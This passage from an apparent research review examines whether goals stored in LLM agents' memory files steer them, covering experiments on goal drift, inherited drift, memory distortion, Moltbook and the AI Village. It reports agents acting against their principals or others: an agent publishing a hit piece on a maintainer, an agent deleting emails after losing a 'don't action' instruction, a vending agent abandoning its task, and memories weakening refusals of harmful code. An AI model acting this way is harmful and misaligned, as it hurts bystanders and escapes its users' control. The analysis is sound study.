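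Kang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition*, came closest to testing a stored objective. They wrote one store and gave it to three models. The store described an assistant for whom rules are non-negotiable and included three memories of resisting pressure to cut corners. Each agent then chose whether to follow or break a workplace rule, and a follow-up message challenged its choice. The test covered 12 regulated fields, with 480 runs for each model in each condition. The table shows how often the agent still followed the rule after the challenge.

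| Model | Without the store | With the store | Effect, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma4-31B | 91.2% | 97.1% | +5.8 (3.3 to 8.7) |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 93.3% | 94.5% | +1.2 (−2.1 to 4.8) |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 94.0% | 93.8% | −0.2 (−2.9 to 2.3) |

The same text clearly helped Gemma and had no detectable effect on the other two. However, the workplace rules remained in the prompt even without the store, so every agent still had the objective. Compliance was also above 90 per cent to begin with, which left little room for the store to raise it.

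Before each scenario, Kang and colleagues asked the agents how they would handle a conflict between policy and pressure. Every model expressed a strong commitment to the rules in every run, with or without the store. Between 3 and 6 per cent of the runs with the store then ended in a violation. Asking an agent about its goals is therefore a poor substitute for watching what it does.

### Two stores and two models

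A decisive experiment would test each of two opposed objectives with each of two differently trained models. Suppose one store contains an instruction for Anna's agent to keep her library books as long as possible, and the other an instruction to return them as soon as possible. The scaffold, fixed prompt and situation stay the same, and neither the prompt nor the log favours either objective. The experimenter first checks that both models can use the library's website, then counts how often each agent renews a book.

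| | Store says "keep" | Store says "return" |
|---|---|---|
| Model P | a | b |
| Model Q | c | d |

Three quantities describe the result:

- effect of the store = ½[(a − b) + (c − d)]
- effect of the weights = ½[(a + b) − (c + d)]
- interaction = (a − b) − (c − d)

The interaction measures how much more the choice of store affects model P than model Q. The renewal rates below are invented, and each row shows a pure case.

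| Where the difference lies | a | b | c | d | Store | Weights | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the store | 90% | 10% | 90% | 10% | 80 | 0 | 0 |
| In the weights | 90% | 90% | 10% | 10% | 0 | 80 | 0 |
| In their interaction | 90% | 10% | 50% | 50% | 40 | 0 | 80 |

In the top row, both models act on the stored text. This supports the weaker sufficiency claim, provided that only one of them has learned to follow instructions. In the middle row, P renews and Q returns regardless of the stored text. In the bottom row, P acts on the stored text and Q ignores it. If the role-play and compliance arguments are right, we should expect something like this last pattern, because text would have its effect only through a trained disposition.

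Real results would mix these patterns. In the experiment by Kang and colleagues, if we treat the missing store as the second column and compare Gemma with GLM, the interaction is 5.8 − (−0.2) = 6.0 points. The two models' intervals don't overlap, so the difference is probably real. Gemma's interval overlaps with DeepSeek's, so the evidence for a difference between those two is weaker.

Published work has filled parts of the table:

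- Kang and colleagues filled the first column for three models but left the store out of the second, where an opposed objective should be.
- Choi and colleagues filled all four cells, because each model worked from its own history and from the other's. Both histories served the same task, however, so they differed in habits and not in objectives.
- Smallville corresponds to one row, with a single model and 25 different stores.
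- *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) gave three models opposed constraints, but in the fixed prompt. The agents readily dropped constraints that conflicted with security or privacy and resisted dropping those that protected them, which suggests that the weights favoured one side.
- *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents* (2026) exchanged two agents' personas and memories in all four combinations. A persona is also text, so this separates two parts of the prompt and leaves the weights out.

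None of these studies tests each of two opposed stored objectives with each of two kinds of training. In such a test, the experimenter would also have to write the memories, as Kang and colleagues did. *Rosetta Memory* (2026) shows that different models write different memories from the same starting point, so if P and Q kept their own notes, their memories would differ as well as their weights.

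### Behaviour can change without a goal

Changing the stored text can change what an agent does without changing its goal. Twin Otto goes to 51st Street instead of 53rd because his notebook gives that address, but he wants to see the same exhibition as Otto. Similarly, Voyager's skill library sped up new tasks but did not carry over the old goal. Smallville's characters were more believable when they had access to memory, but this does not show that they pursued any goals.

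Experience-following makes this harder to judge. Suppose the library agent has twenty records of successful renewals, along with the sentence "Keep Anna's loans from going overdue." When it renews another book, it may be acting on the sentence or copying the records. The experimenter could tell which by having another reader reserve the book, so that the library refuses to renew it. An agent that acts on the sentence should then arrange for Anna to return the book, while one that copies the records will probably keep trying to renew it.

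One such case could still be luck or another habit from training. The evidence would be better if the agent found a suitable way around each of many obstacles, and if editing the one sentence changed all of those responses. A dispositionalist would then have good reason to say the agent has a desire. Butlin would still want to know whether failing to return the book on time would lead the agent to revise any of its other goals.

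## Where do the objectives in memory come from?

If one stored sentence can direct an agent for weeks, it matters who wrote it. Even if the model wrote the sentence, the goal may not have originated in the agent's own memory, because the model may have paraphrased its instructions.

### Tracing an objective backwards

After a run of fines, the library agent stored a resolution to check due dates every morning. Four questions would help trace that resolution to its source.

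1. Who wrote the first version? Search the files, logs and summaries for the earliest record of the objective in any wording, and note whether a developer, a user or the model produced it.
2. Which prompt led to it? If the model wrote it, recover the full context of that call. Look for a request to set a goal, and for phrases that reappear in the objective.
3. Which events fed it? Run the call again with one event removed or changed, for instance without the fines, and see whether the model still writes the objective.
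4. Would another model write the same thing? Give the original context to a differently trained model.

The last two steps need to be repeated several times, because a model can give different answers to the same context. If the resolution no longer appears when the fines are removed, experience contributed to it. If two models draw different resolutions from the same fines, their training also contributed. For Isabella's party, the first question is enough, because researchers planted the intention.

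A new objective may be a *subgoal*, which serves some other goal, or a *final goal*, which doesn't. Voyager's proposal to smelt iron was a subgoal because it served the instruction in its fixed prompt to discover diverse things. One way to tell the two apart is to withdraw the larger goal. If Anna closes her library account, an agent that checked due dates only to look after her loans should stop checking. If it continues, the check has become a final goal or perhaps just a habit. Any agent that plans will produce new subgoals, so a new final goal would be much stronger evidence for the origin claim. The published cases contain many new subgoals but no clear example of a new final goal.

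### Agents with no assigned task

One way to look for self-generated goals is to give an agent memory but no task. In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2025) did this with six models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI.

The agent ran in cycles. In each one, the model could read, write, search and delete entries in a database, or send a message to a human operator, who replied but usually didn't start conversations. As soon as the model finished its response, the scaffold called it again with the full history, and the response served as a private note for the next cycle. The system prompt included the sentence "You have no external task and can do what you want." Each of the six models had three runs of ten cycles, for 18 runs in all.

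Szeider sorted the runs into three patterns. Some agents built things, some ran experiments on themselves, and some philosophised about their own nature.

| Model | Built things | Experimented on itself | Philosophised | One of its projects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3 | 0 | 0 | A personal knowledge-management system |
| o3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | An algorithm modelled on ant colonies |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0 | 0 | 3 | Identity and the Ship of Theseus |
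| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 2 | 1 | A test of whether creative skills transfer |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 1 | 2 | Predicting its own first action in the next cycle |
| Grok 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Emotions built as memory functions |

The ant project came from a run in which o3 began by setting itself the objective "Build a rich knowledge base through continuous exploration". The system prompt introduces the agent as "designed for continuous exploration" and describes its database of memories. The model wrote the objective, but largely by restating its instructions, and the database held no earlier experiences to draw on.

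The same agent's later aims came more from its own notes. It studied how ants mark routes with pheromones, and while analysing how algorithms based on this fail, it came up with a "negative pheromone" that repels instead of attracting. In later cycles it wrote pseudocode, worked through the mathematics of a two-route example, and planned an experiment. It then wrote a simulation, which it couldn't run, and checked the code for errors. The prompt doesn't mention ants, and each step built on the one before. But all of this was a way of exploring, so the new objectives were subgoals.

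The operator also steered some runs. When an Opus agent connected Gödel's incompleteness theorems to its own situation, the operator questioned the connection, and the agent turned from philosophical analogies to scientific theories of consciousness. When one Gemini agent asked about its purpose, the operator told it to generate its own goals.

The differences between models suggest that the weights influence the objectives. Every run started with the same prompt and an empty store, yet all six runs with OpenAI's models built things and all three Opus runs turned to philosophy. If someone shuffled the 18 runs' labels at random, all six OpenAI runs would get the building label about once in 2,650 shuffles. That figure slightly overstates the pattern, because the categories came from the same runs and nobody had predicted which models would cluster. Szeider also used different temperatures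 (a setting for how random the output is) and output limits for different models. Still, the consistency is hard to explain without some effect of training.

This counts against the origin claim, because an objective that the model writes in its first cycle, when memory is still empty, can't have come from memory. The prompt probably contributed to the philosophy too, since it describes the agent as existing in cycles and writing notes to itself. Running the agent with a prompt that omits those details would show how much they contributed.

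Szeider came close to asking the fourth question in the tracing procedure. After the tenth cycle, each of the six models took over all 18 histories in turn and rated its own level of experience from 1, for none, to 10, for a rich mental life like a human's. Given Sonnet's histories, GPT-5 gave an average rating of 3.7 and Grok 9.3, so the same histories led to different ratings. But Grok's rating was 1.0 when it continued from its own histories, so the text also had a large effect. If Szeider had asked each model for its next project instead of a rating, the same design would have tested where objectives come from.

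Models also behaved very differently from one another in Emergence World, a simulated society in which, as Shaastra reports, agents formed governments, committed crimes and began romances. According to Fortune (2026), agents running on Gemini committed 683 crimes in 15 days. Those running on GPT-5-mini committed only two, but their run ended after seven days because they neglected their own survival. These figures cover only the agents' conduct, and there appears to have been only one run per model, so it's unclear how much of the difference was luck. Still, they make it less likely that the differences Szeider found are peculiar to Szeider's setup.

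### Free weeks in the AI Village

The AI Village, a project of the research group AI Digest, gives agents computers and a shared chat. According to Asterisk's *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, it had grown from four agents to 27. The organisers usually set a goal that lasts one to three weeks, but every few weeks they let the agents choose the goal.

AI Digest's *Choose your own goal!* (2025) describes one such week, in which an organiser wrote that he wasn't going to give the agents a goal and encouraged each to choose its own. They worked on generative art, news digests and a bot that fetches pictures from NASA. In February 2026 the message also urged them to keep performing actions and not to "sleep, wait, or monitor". AI Digest reports that one agent responded by planning an "AI Village Time Capsule", an interactive archive.

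An agent told to choose a goal and keep busy will name one, so having a goal shows little. The goal's content is more informative. The time capsule is about the Village itself, which suggests that the agent's history there contributed to the idea. A model without that history might have proposed a time capsule about something else.

Some agents responded to trouble with their computers by starting a project that nobody had assigned. AI Digest's *Pursue whatever you'd like to* reports that during a free week in August 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro announced that it would document all the "platform instabilities" the agents had met. Most of these were probably the agents' own mistakes. AI Digest's *Each agent* (2025) reports that in December, agents with a free choice again began by documenting supposed bugs. After one of the creators reminded them that most were user errors, they moved on to tools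 such as a memory-management protocol.

The organisers requested a goal but didn't ask for bug reports, so the topic seems to have come from the models' experience, and a person's correction helped end the focus on bugs. But the models may also have had a trained tendency to blame the platform. The accounts of these weeks come from summaries by Claude Sonnet 4.5, which AI Digest warns may contain errors. The Village also isn't a controlled experiment.

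The Village's organisers gave the agents the goal "Do random acts of kindness" for Christmas Day 2025. The agents sent people thank-you emails, and the programmer Simon Willison traced one to the Village after its recipient, Rob Pike, objected. The organisers didn't choose that method, but sending the emails was clearly a subgoal of the goal they had set.

### Experience that changes what an agent aims at

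An agent can learn the wrong aim from past success even if nobody writes that aim down as an objective. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Your Agent May Misevolve* by giving models memories of earlier tasks while keeping their weights fixed.

In the first test, a coding agent based on Qwen3-Coder-480B worked through software problems for three rounds and distilled strategies from its attempts. The researchers then put those strategies into its context and asked it to write harmful code. Its refusal rate fell from 99.4 per cent without memory to 54.4 per cent with the strategies, and its rate of successfully producing harmful code rose from 0.6 to 20.6 per cent.

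The strategies came from ordinary programming, so their large effect is surprising. One explanation is that a context full of problem-solving advice makes a request look like another problem to solve. Comparing the strategies with an equally long block of unrelated text would show whether the advice mattered or whether any long addition weakens refusals.

The second test used 40 cases from sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each case listed past actions and the feedback they received, followed by a new request. In one medical case, reassurance and breathing exercises had received good feedback from earlier patients. When a new user said they had been shot, Gemini 2.5 Pro offered reassurance and suggested deep breathing.

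Without memory, none of the seven models gave an unsafe answer. With memory, an average of 71.8 per cent of answers were unsafe, meaning they followed what had earned good feedback at the expense of the user or the business. When Shao and colleagues told the models to treat the memories as references and decide independently, the rate fell to 51.4 per cent. The researchers wrote these memories themselves, so the test shows that a history can redirect an agent, but not that an agent would build up such a history on its own.

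In a longer simulation, an agent based on Qwen2.5-72B served simulated customers for 100 rounds, and the researchers gave it ten test requests every ten rounds. Its answers stayed about equally safe until round 60, when they suddenly became much less safe. According to the logs, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund between rounds 50 and 60 and received a high rating, after which it associated refunds with good ratings.

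The tracing procedure can be applied here because the model acquired the tendency during the run, and a particular event seems to have set it off. Rerunning the simulation from round 50 with a low rating for that refund would test this. But the refunds look like a subgoal, since they were a way of getting high ratings. If the agent kept giving refunds after customers began to rate them badly, the refunds would have started to become a goal in themselves, as with the system that kept collecting keys it no longer needed for its chests.

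Experience can also make an agent's aims smaller. Ou, a software developer, let a group of agents improve a program for a week. After each round, one agent set new goals based on the results. The work began with substantial features and declined into renaming variables and adjusting log formats. Ou hadn't chosen these goals, and they depended on what the agents had done before. But they were still subgoals of improving the program, even as they contributed less and less to it. It is unclear whether a fresh agent, given only the finished program, would have proposed the same trivial changes.

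### Moltbook and the question of who is posting

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened on 28 January 2026, at first seemed to be a much larger source of spontaneous goals. Agents discussed their consciousness, founded a religion about crustaceans called Crustafarianism and published manifestos against humanity. According to Platformer's *Five ways of thinking about Moltbook*, one person's agent created the religion and built a website for it.

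Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to separate the agents' own activity from that of the people behind them. Many agents ran on OpenClaw, whose scheduled calls bring an agent back to the site at regular intervals, often every four hours or more. A person who tells an agent to post can do so at any time. Li therefore measured the irregularity of each account's posts by their coefficient of variation:

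CoV = σ / μ

where μ is the average gap between posts and σ is the standard deviation of the gaps. Suppose an account's gaps are 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours. Their average is 4 hours and the CoV is about 0.2. Gaps of 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 14 hours have the same average but a CoV of about 1.4.

Li classified 15.3 per cent of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts as autonomous, because their CoV was below 0.5, and 54.8 per cent as human-influenced, because theirs was above 1.0. The rest were unclear. Li then looked for the first post on each of six themes that had attracted attention, and compared how common each theme was before and after a 44-hour shutdown.

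| Theme | Timing of the first account to post on it | Fall in prevalence after the shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Consciousness | Irregular | 2.5-fold |
| Crustafarianism | Irregular | 2.9-fold |
| Cryptocurrency promotion | Irregular | 2.5-fold |
| Hostility to humans | Mixed | 7.2-fold |
| Talk of "my human" | Unclassified | 3.9-fold |
| Secret languages | Unclassified | 1.6-fold |

No theme began with a clearly autonomous account, and Li attributes the first four themes to people. That suspicion is reasonable, but the evidence is weaker than the percentages make it look, because a theme can also become less common as its novelty wears off. Talk of "my human" also fell sharply, and Li attributes that to an interruption in the platform's own suggestions, so a fall doesn't by itself show that a person started a theme.

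Li relies mainly on the shutdown to check the timing method, because neither the wording of posts nor the ownership of accounts was significantly associated with its results. But the paper gives conflicting descriptions of what happened when the site came back. In one, accounts under human influence returned first because people had to log their agents in again. In the other, regular agents resumed before their operators did, without needing to be logged in again.

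Timing also can't show who wrote an agent's objectives. If someone wrote an agent's whole character on Monday and left it to post every four hours for the rest of the week, its CoV would be low. *When Agents Talk* (2026), a study of security on Moltbook, argues that people largely determine what the agents believe and discuss, through files such as `SOUL.md`, `HEARTBEAT.md` and `MEMORY.md`. It describes the agents as closer to programmable personas than to independent actors. Many objectives do start this way, but OpenClaw agents can generally rewrite these files, so the current text may no longer be what a person wrote.

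The best-traced example in Li's paper is the phrase "my human", which appeared in instructions that Moltbook supplied to agents, including a suggestion to share something they had helped their human with that day. The platform had therefore suggested both the subject and the wording of thousands of posts that an observer might have taken as signs of a growing bond between agents and their owners.

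In other cases, the source is harder to identify. Astral Codex Ten's *Moltbook* describes an agent called AI-Noon, whose owner uses it to remind him of Islamic prayer times. On the network, it took on the personality of a Muslim jurist. If the owner never asked for this, the role came from the reminders and what the model had learned about Islam in training. One could test this by giving another model the same reminders and sending it to the same discussions.

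### Who wrote MJ Rathbun's character file?

A few weeks after Moltbook opened, an agent's stored character became evidence in a dispute between two people. Scott Shambaugh helps maintain matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. Willison reported in February 2026 that an account that appeared to run on OpenClaw had proposed a small change to make the library faster, and that Shambaugh had closed the proposal. The agent, which used the name MJ Rathbun, then published an 1,100-word attack on him. In a passage quoted by 404 Media, the agent complained that he had "decided that AI agents aren't welcome contributors".

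Shambaugh gave his account in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* on his blog, The Shamblog. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* reports that the agent's operator came forward anonymously in mid-February and called the project a social experiment. The operator said the agent was assigned to find and fix bugs in scientific software and submit the fixes. The operator also had it write a blog about its work, and mostly sent it short messages such as "respond how you want". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication.

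The agent's `SOUL.md` describes it as a "scientific programming God". The file's instructions are to have strong opinions, not to stand down when it is right, not to let humans or AI bully it, and to champion free speech. The file contains no instruction to harm anyone, and its "only real rule" begins "Don't be an asshole", but the attack happened anyway.

Shambaugh estimates a 75 per cent chance that the agent wrote the post without direction, a 20 per cent chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5 per cent chance that a person wrote it or prompted it in an ordinary chat. His main evidence for autonomy is that the agent worked day and night for 59 hours, as an earlier post on The Shamblog shows, and published the attack eight hours in. That makes it very likely that a program was running the account. It is weaker evidence that nobody instructed the program, since one short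 message could have started the attack without interrupting the agent's other work.

Even if the agent acted alone, someone or something wrote the lines it seems to have acted on. Shambaugh considers whether the operator wrote the file roughly as it stands or the agent gradually edited it into that form. He thinks the truth is somewhere in between.

The file still includes the OpenClaw template's line inviting the agent to evolve it, and many other lines resemble a model's prose. The operator claimed not to know when "Don't stand down" and "Champion Free Speech" had entered the file, and mentioned that the agent had spent time on Moltbook early on. The agent's own statement, "I wrote this. Or maybe it was written for me," does not settle where the lines came from.

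Some lines, however, contain mistakes that a model would be unlikely to make, such as "Your a scientific programming God" and "1st ammendment". The operator also had a reason to play down any part in writing them. In the copy on Shambaugh's blog, "Don't stand down" is the only instruction with curly apostrophes. Shambaugh points out that the operator's statement also has curly apostrophes, while the agent's posts have straight ones. This is consistent with a person having pasted the line in, but the agent could have copied it from elsewhere.

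The tracing procedure stops at its first question here because the file's edit history isn't public. The fourth question would also be hard to answer, since the operator switched between models from several companies and it is unclear which one wrote the attack.

If Shambaugh is right that the post was meant to shame him into accepting the code, then attacking him was a subgoal, however it arose, because it served the operator's assignment to get fixes into scientific software. The line about free speech is a better candidate for a new final goal, because championing free speech doesn't help fix bugs. If the agent added that line without being asked, it would be the closest thing in these cases to a final goal that arose in memory. But the line misspells "amendment" as "ammendment", so a person probably wrote at least part of it.

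## Do stored objectives last?

The line "Champion Free Speech" in MJ Rathbun's character file could guide the agent only while it stayed in the file and the model kept acting on it, no matter who wrote it. A stored objective can fail over time because a search misses it, repeated summarising changes it, recent text outweighs it, or a false entry replaces it. Researchers call a gradual departure from an agent's original objective *goal drift*, but some of these failures are sudden, as when a single compaction permanently removes a sentence.

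### Notes the agent never reads

In *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), language models ran a simulated vending-machine business. Each agent started with $500, paid a $2 daily fee, and had to order goods by email, set prices and keep the machine stocked. The context held only the latest 30,000 tokens of history, so the agent also had a scratchpad, a store of labelled values and a database it could search by meaning.

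Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote a long daily summary in the scratchpad, including a comment on whether the day had been good or bad, and never read any of it back. It still did better than the other models, with an average final worth of $2,218 over five runs, against $844 for the one person who tried the task. In its best run, it followed the same routine throughout. The model was probably able to keep the business going because it could see in its recent history what it had done the day before. The scaffold also helped by prompting the model to continue its mission whenever it stopped using its tools.

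If the only stored copy of an objective is in notes the agent doesn't read, the objective stops having any effect once newer messages push the original request out of the context.

Arjmandi (2026), in *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes*, calls this *commitment drift*, in which the agent abandons an intention because it is missing from later contexts. In *binding drift*, the intention and the things it concerns are both in the context, but the model loses the connection between them. The library agent would show commitment drift if it renewed nothing on Friday, and binding drift if it renewed the wrong book.

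Arjmandi tested the distinction with an agent that plays ARC-AGI-3 games, in which the player must discover the rules. The model proposes goals, hypotheses and actions, and ordinary code controls what the agent accepts as true. One component stores a plan that the agent consults when it acts. Another repeats each active goal in the prompt together with the objects it concerns. Arjmandi switched these components off separately and together. In every version, the code also computed the plan the full system would have followed, kept it hidden from the model, and compared the agent's actions with it.

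| Version | Binding errors | Plan abandoned |
|---|---|---|
| Both components | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| No link between goals and objects | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| No stored plan | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Neither | Undefined | Undefined |

The experiment's design almost guarantees the jump from 0.00 to 1.00. Without the plan store, the agent never saw the plan that the code compared its actions with, so it could have followed the plan only by coincidence. The result is still somewhat informative, because the model had the active goals in its prompt and didn't arrive at the same steps from them.

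The test provides even less evidence about binding drift, which didn't occur in any version. Code determines which object an action hits and catches mistakes, so removing the reminder had no effect on this measure. A second game gave the same result. The abandonment figure comes from one game, and Arjmandi could calculate it for only two of the three runs without a plan store. Arjmandi prominently reports that the agent completed no levels in 52 runs, so it is unclear whether sticking to its plans helped.

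### Losing an instruction in a summary

Even when retrieval works, it can return the wrong objective if earlier summaries have altered it. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (Lam, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who likes mild spicy food. One summary drops "mild", a later one changes "likes" to "loves", and eventually the agent recommends ghost pepper wings. Each version is a plausible summary of the one before, but the agent never checks it against what the user said.

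An objective can also turn into a description. "Keep Anna's loans from going overdue" might become "Anna worries about overdue loans" and then "Anna is a keen library user". The last sentence is true, but it no longer contains a task for the agent.

Lam and colleagues measure such distortion by comparing embeddings:

δ = 1 − sim(E(M), E(K))

Here M is the current memory, K is an accurate record, E converts each into an embedding, and sim is the cosine similarity of the two embeddings. One proposal is to keep a permanent log of the original events and periodically correct the memory against it. If each rewriting adds an error of at most ε, the total error can reach Tε after T rewritings, but correcting the memory after every N rewritings limits it to about Nε. For illustration, if ε were 0.01, the error could reach 0.5 after fifty rewritings, while corrections after every ten would limit it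 to about 0.1.

This bound assumes that each correction restores the memory almost completely, which is the hard part. The measure could also miss the errors that matter most for objectives, since a summary that omits the word "don't" may have nearly the same embedding as the original. Lam and colleagues offer a framework and hypotheses for others to test, but they report no measurements of how fast memories become distorted or how well their remedy works.

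The best-known case of an instruction lost in compaction involves Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab. In February 2026 she asked an OpenClaw agent to suggest which emails to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to" (TechBriefly, 2026). The workflow had run well for weeks on a test inbox (Goldman, 2026). Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes her as saying that her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, which "lost my original instruction". The agent began deleting emails, and she had to run to the computer because she couldn't stop it from her phone.

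Accounts of the damage differ. Goldman reports that the agent deleted the entire inbox, and TechBriefly reports that it deleted more than 200 emails. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only a reported attempt to delete them.

The agent was still sorting emails after it lost the restriction. A screenshot described by Willison includes a command to trash everything older than 15 February that wasn't on a "keep list". A summary of a long job may well preserve what the agent has been doing better than it preserves a prohibition, because the work fills the transcript and the prohibition appears once.

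The diagnosis is Yue's own, and a summary from before the deletions would be better evidence. She also thought she might have missed a "be proactive" instruction when removing them from the agent's files, and a leftover instruction could have contributed. If compaction was the cause, putting the restriction in `AGENTS.md` would probably have helped, since OpenClaw loads that file in every session. MemGPT's overflow procedure would at least have kept her message in a searchable history.

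### When recent text outweighs the goal

An objective can also lose its influence while its full text remains in the context. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, showed this with a simulated investment fund. The system prompt gave the agent one goal, either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. Over 30 simulated quarters, the agent received emails and news articles that favoured the other goal, such as a pension trustee's complaint about poor returns. No message directly ordered the agent to change its goal.

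Arike and colleagues measured drift by comparing each run with one that had no such pressure:

drift = φ₀ − φ₁

where φ₀ is the share of the available budget that the agent put into stocks serving its goal without pressure, and φ₁ is the share with pressure. If the share falls from 80 to 60 per cent, the drift is 0.2. A rise counts as zero.

The experiments covered Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, with 20 runs for each condition. When the prompt simply stated the goal, drift reached between 0.51 and 0.93 for making profits and between 0.25 and 0.37 for the emissions goal. Drift was lower in every case, and the difference was large, when the prompt also told the agent that this was its "one and only goal" and that it should ignore the other goal.

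The models' training also seems to have mattered. Messages worked best when they appealed to the agent's helpfulness, harmlessness or honesty, for example by describing how a change would help pensioners. Blunt demands worked less well. This fits the view that stored text affects agents through their trained dispositions, and that competing text can work through the same dispositions.

In a harder test, the prompt told the agent to maximise profits as a step towards reducing emissions, and to switch to reducing emissions once the fund reached a certain size. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 quarters of maximising profits. Claude 3.5 Sonnet bought the right stocks in all 240 runs, even after a profit phase of 64 quarters and more than 90,000 tokens, though in the hardest condition it kept a few stocks it should have sold. The agents were generally worse at selling old holdings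 than at buying suitable new ones.

The agents in Arike and colleagues' experiments appear to have drifted by continuing whatever pattern their own history contained, much like the agents that copied stored solutions in Xiong and colleagues' experiments. Distance from the original instruction doesn't seem to be the main cause. When Arike and colleagues replaced the profit phase with one token repeated to the same length, drift was mostly much lower. When they instead replaced the agent's past outputs with random strings, drift rose as the strings accumulated. They call this evidence only suggestive, because most of the correlations behind it were not statistically significant.

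### Inheriting another agent's drift

If agents copy the pattern in their history, a history of drift should be more dangerous than a hostile email. Menon, Saebo and colleagues tested this in *Inherited Goal Drift*, using the same investment fund with newer models: GPT-5.1, GPT-5-mini, Qwen3-235B, and two versions each of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of which was a "thinking" model that reasons at length before it answers. They also tested an older model, GPT-4o-mini.

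They scored the agent's holdings at each step:

GDₜ = 0.5 − 0.5 × (S − M) / B

where S is the money in stocks that serve the goal, M is the money in stocks that work against it, and B is the total budget. An agent with everything in the right stocks scores 0, and one with everything in the wrong stocks scores 1. A split of 80 to 20 scores 0.2. Unlike the score that Arike and colleagues used, this one returns to zero if the agent corrects its course.

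When emails directly pressured the models to abandon their profit goal, every model except GPT-4o-mini showed little or no drift over 30 steps. The researchers then took a run in which GPT-4o-mini had drifted and had the newer models continue it for ten more steps, with the profit goal still in the system prompt. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had resisted the emails, continued the drift and generally increased it.

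Menon and colleagues also had the newer models take over from GPT-4o-mini after a goal switch. GPT-4o-mini had pursued low emissions as a temporary goal for 16 or 32 steps, followed by ten steps in which it should have returned to pursuing profits.

| Test | Models that consistently pursued the right goal |
|---|---|
| Direct pressure for 30 steps | All except GPT-4o-mini |
| Taking over a run that had drifted under pressure | GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini |
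| Taking over after a 16-step temporary aim | GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash (thinking) |
| Taking over after a 32-step temporary aim | GPT-5.1 |

Most of the models that failed these takeovers could still identify the right goal. After pursuing the earlier aim for 32 steps, they put new money into profitable stocks but kept the old environmental ones. This counts as drift because the prompt explicitly required them to use the whole budget, including existing holdings, and the same models had done so in other tests. In other cases, unclear instructions explain some of the drift. GPT-5-mini consistently returned fully to the profit goal when the prompt included this requirement, but had trouble doing so when it didn't.

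When the agents that Arike and colleagues tested had drifted, they often named the wrong goal, so asking them would have revealed the problem. The newer models, however, could often name the right goal while still holding the wrong stocks.

A model that tends to obey its system prompt can still inherit drift. When a user's message directly contradicted the system prompt, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini followed the system prompt in every run. Qwen3-235B did so next most often, yet it was among the models that most readily inherited drift.

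Another test bears directly on the persistence claim, that a goal lasts only because its text lasts. After an agent had pursued profits for 15 steps, the researchers rewrote its system prompt to contain only the emissions goal. The GPT and Gemini models switched at once, and the thinking version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually did too. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude consistently kept pursuing profits. The prompt no longer stated the old goal, but the history still contained 15 steps of acting on it. Because the history is also text, this result is consistent with the persistence claim. Someone who edits an agent's goal file may therefore see no change until they also deal with its log.

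Inherited drift also depends on the task. In a simulated emergency room, the agent had to place insured patients ahead of uninsured ones, while messages and patients' deaths put pressure on it to treat the sickest first. After taking over a run that had drifted under this pressure, only Qwen3-235B continued to drift noticeably. Menon and colleagues suggest that sorting a queue leaves less room for ambiguity than managing a portfolio. The models may also have favored one of the competing values. Each condition had only five runs.

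The investment results also have limits. The drifting history in the pressure test came from a single GPT-4o-mini run, so a quirk of that run might have influenced every model that continued it. The agents also chose between two sharply opposed goals, which real work rarely requires. And they received the entire transcript, whereas an agent that retrieves a few records might see less of the pattern, or only the drifting part.

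### Pursuing something that isn't there

In most of the drift experiments, the prompt contained the correct goal. A false entry can do more damage because the agent may treat it as a fact about the world and reinterpret its goal to fit.

The worst runs in *Vending-Bench* usually began with a small mistake about a delivery. An email gave the expected date, and the agent assumed that morning that the goods had arrived, although they might come later in the day. Its attempt to restock the machine then failed. Waiting would have been enough, but the agents often began trying to solve a problem that didn't exist.

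In Claude 3.5 Sonnet's shortest run, the model also mistook ten days without sales for the condition that would end the business, which was actually ten days without paying the fee. In message 245, it announced that the business had closed. It then treated the continuing $2 charges as theft and wrote to the FBI. When the scaffold prompted it to continue its mission, it replied, "No mission can continue". It had not gone back to running the machine when the run ended at message 1,076. It still had most of its money when this episode began, so nothing in the simulation forced it to stop.

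Each refusal became part of the history for the next call, which may explain why the false belief lasted so long. A reminder of the mission was only one line among many messages describing the business as dead. An agent using Gemini 2.0 Flash recovered from a similar belief, but only after hundreds of messages, when it reread an email and noticed that the goods had arrived after its attempt to restock.

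Backlund and Petersson checked whether agents failed because their memory filled up. Across nine models, the correlation between the day the context filled and the day sales stopped was only 0.167. Sonnet kept selling for an average of 51 days after its context filled, while Claude 3.5 Haiku stopped 24 days before. Nine averages are too few to rule out a connection, but simple forgetting doesn't explain the pattern well. These results come from models released by early 2025. *AutoVend* (2026) reports that a successor, *Vending-Bench 2*, extends the task to a simulated year.

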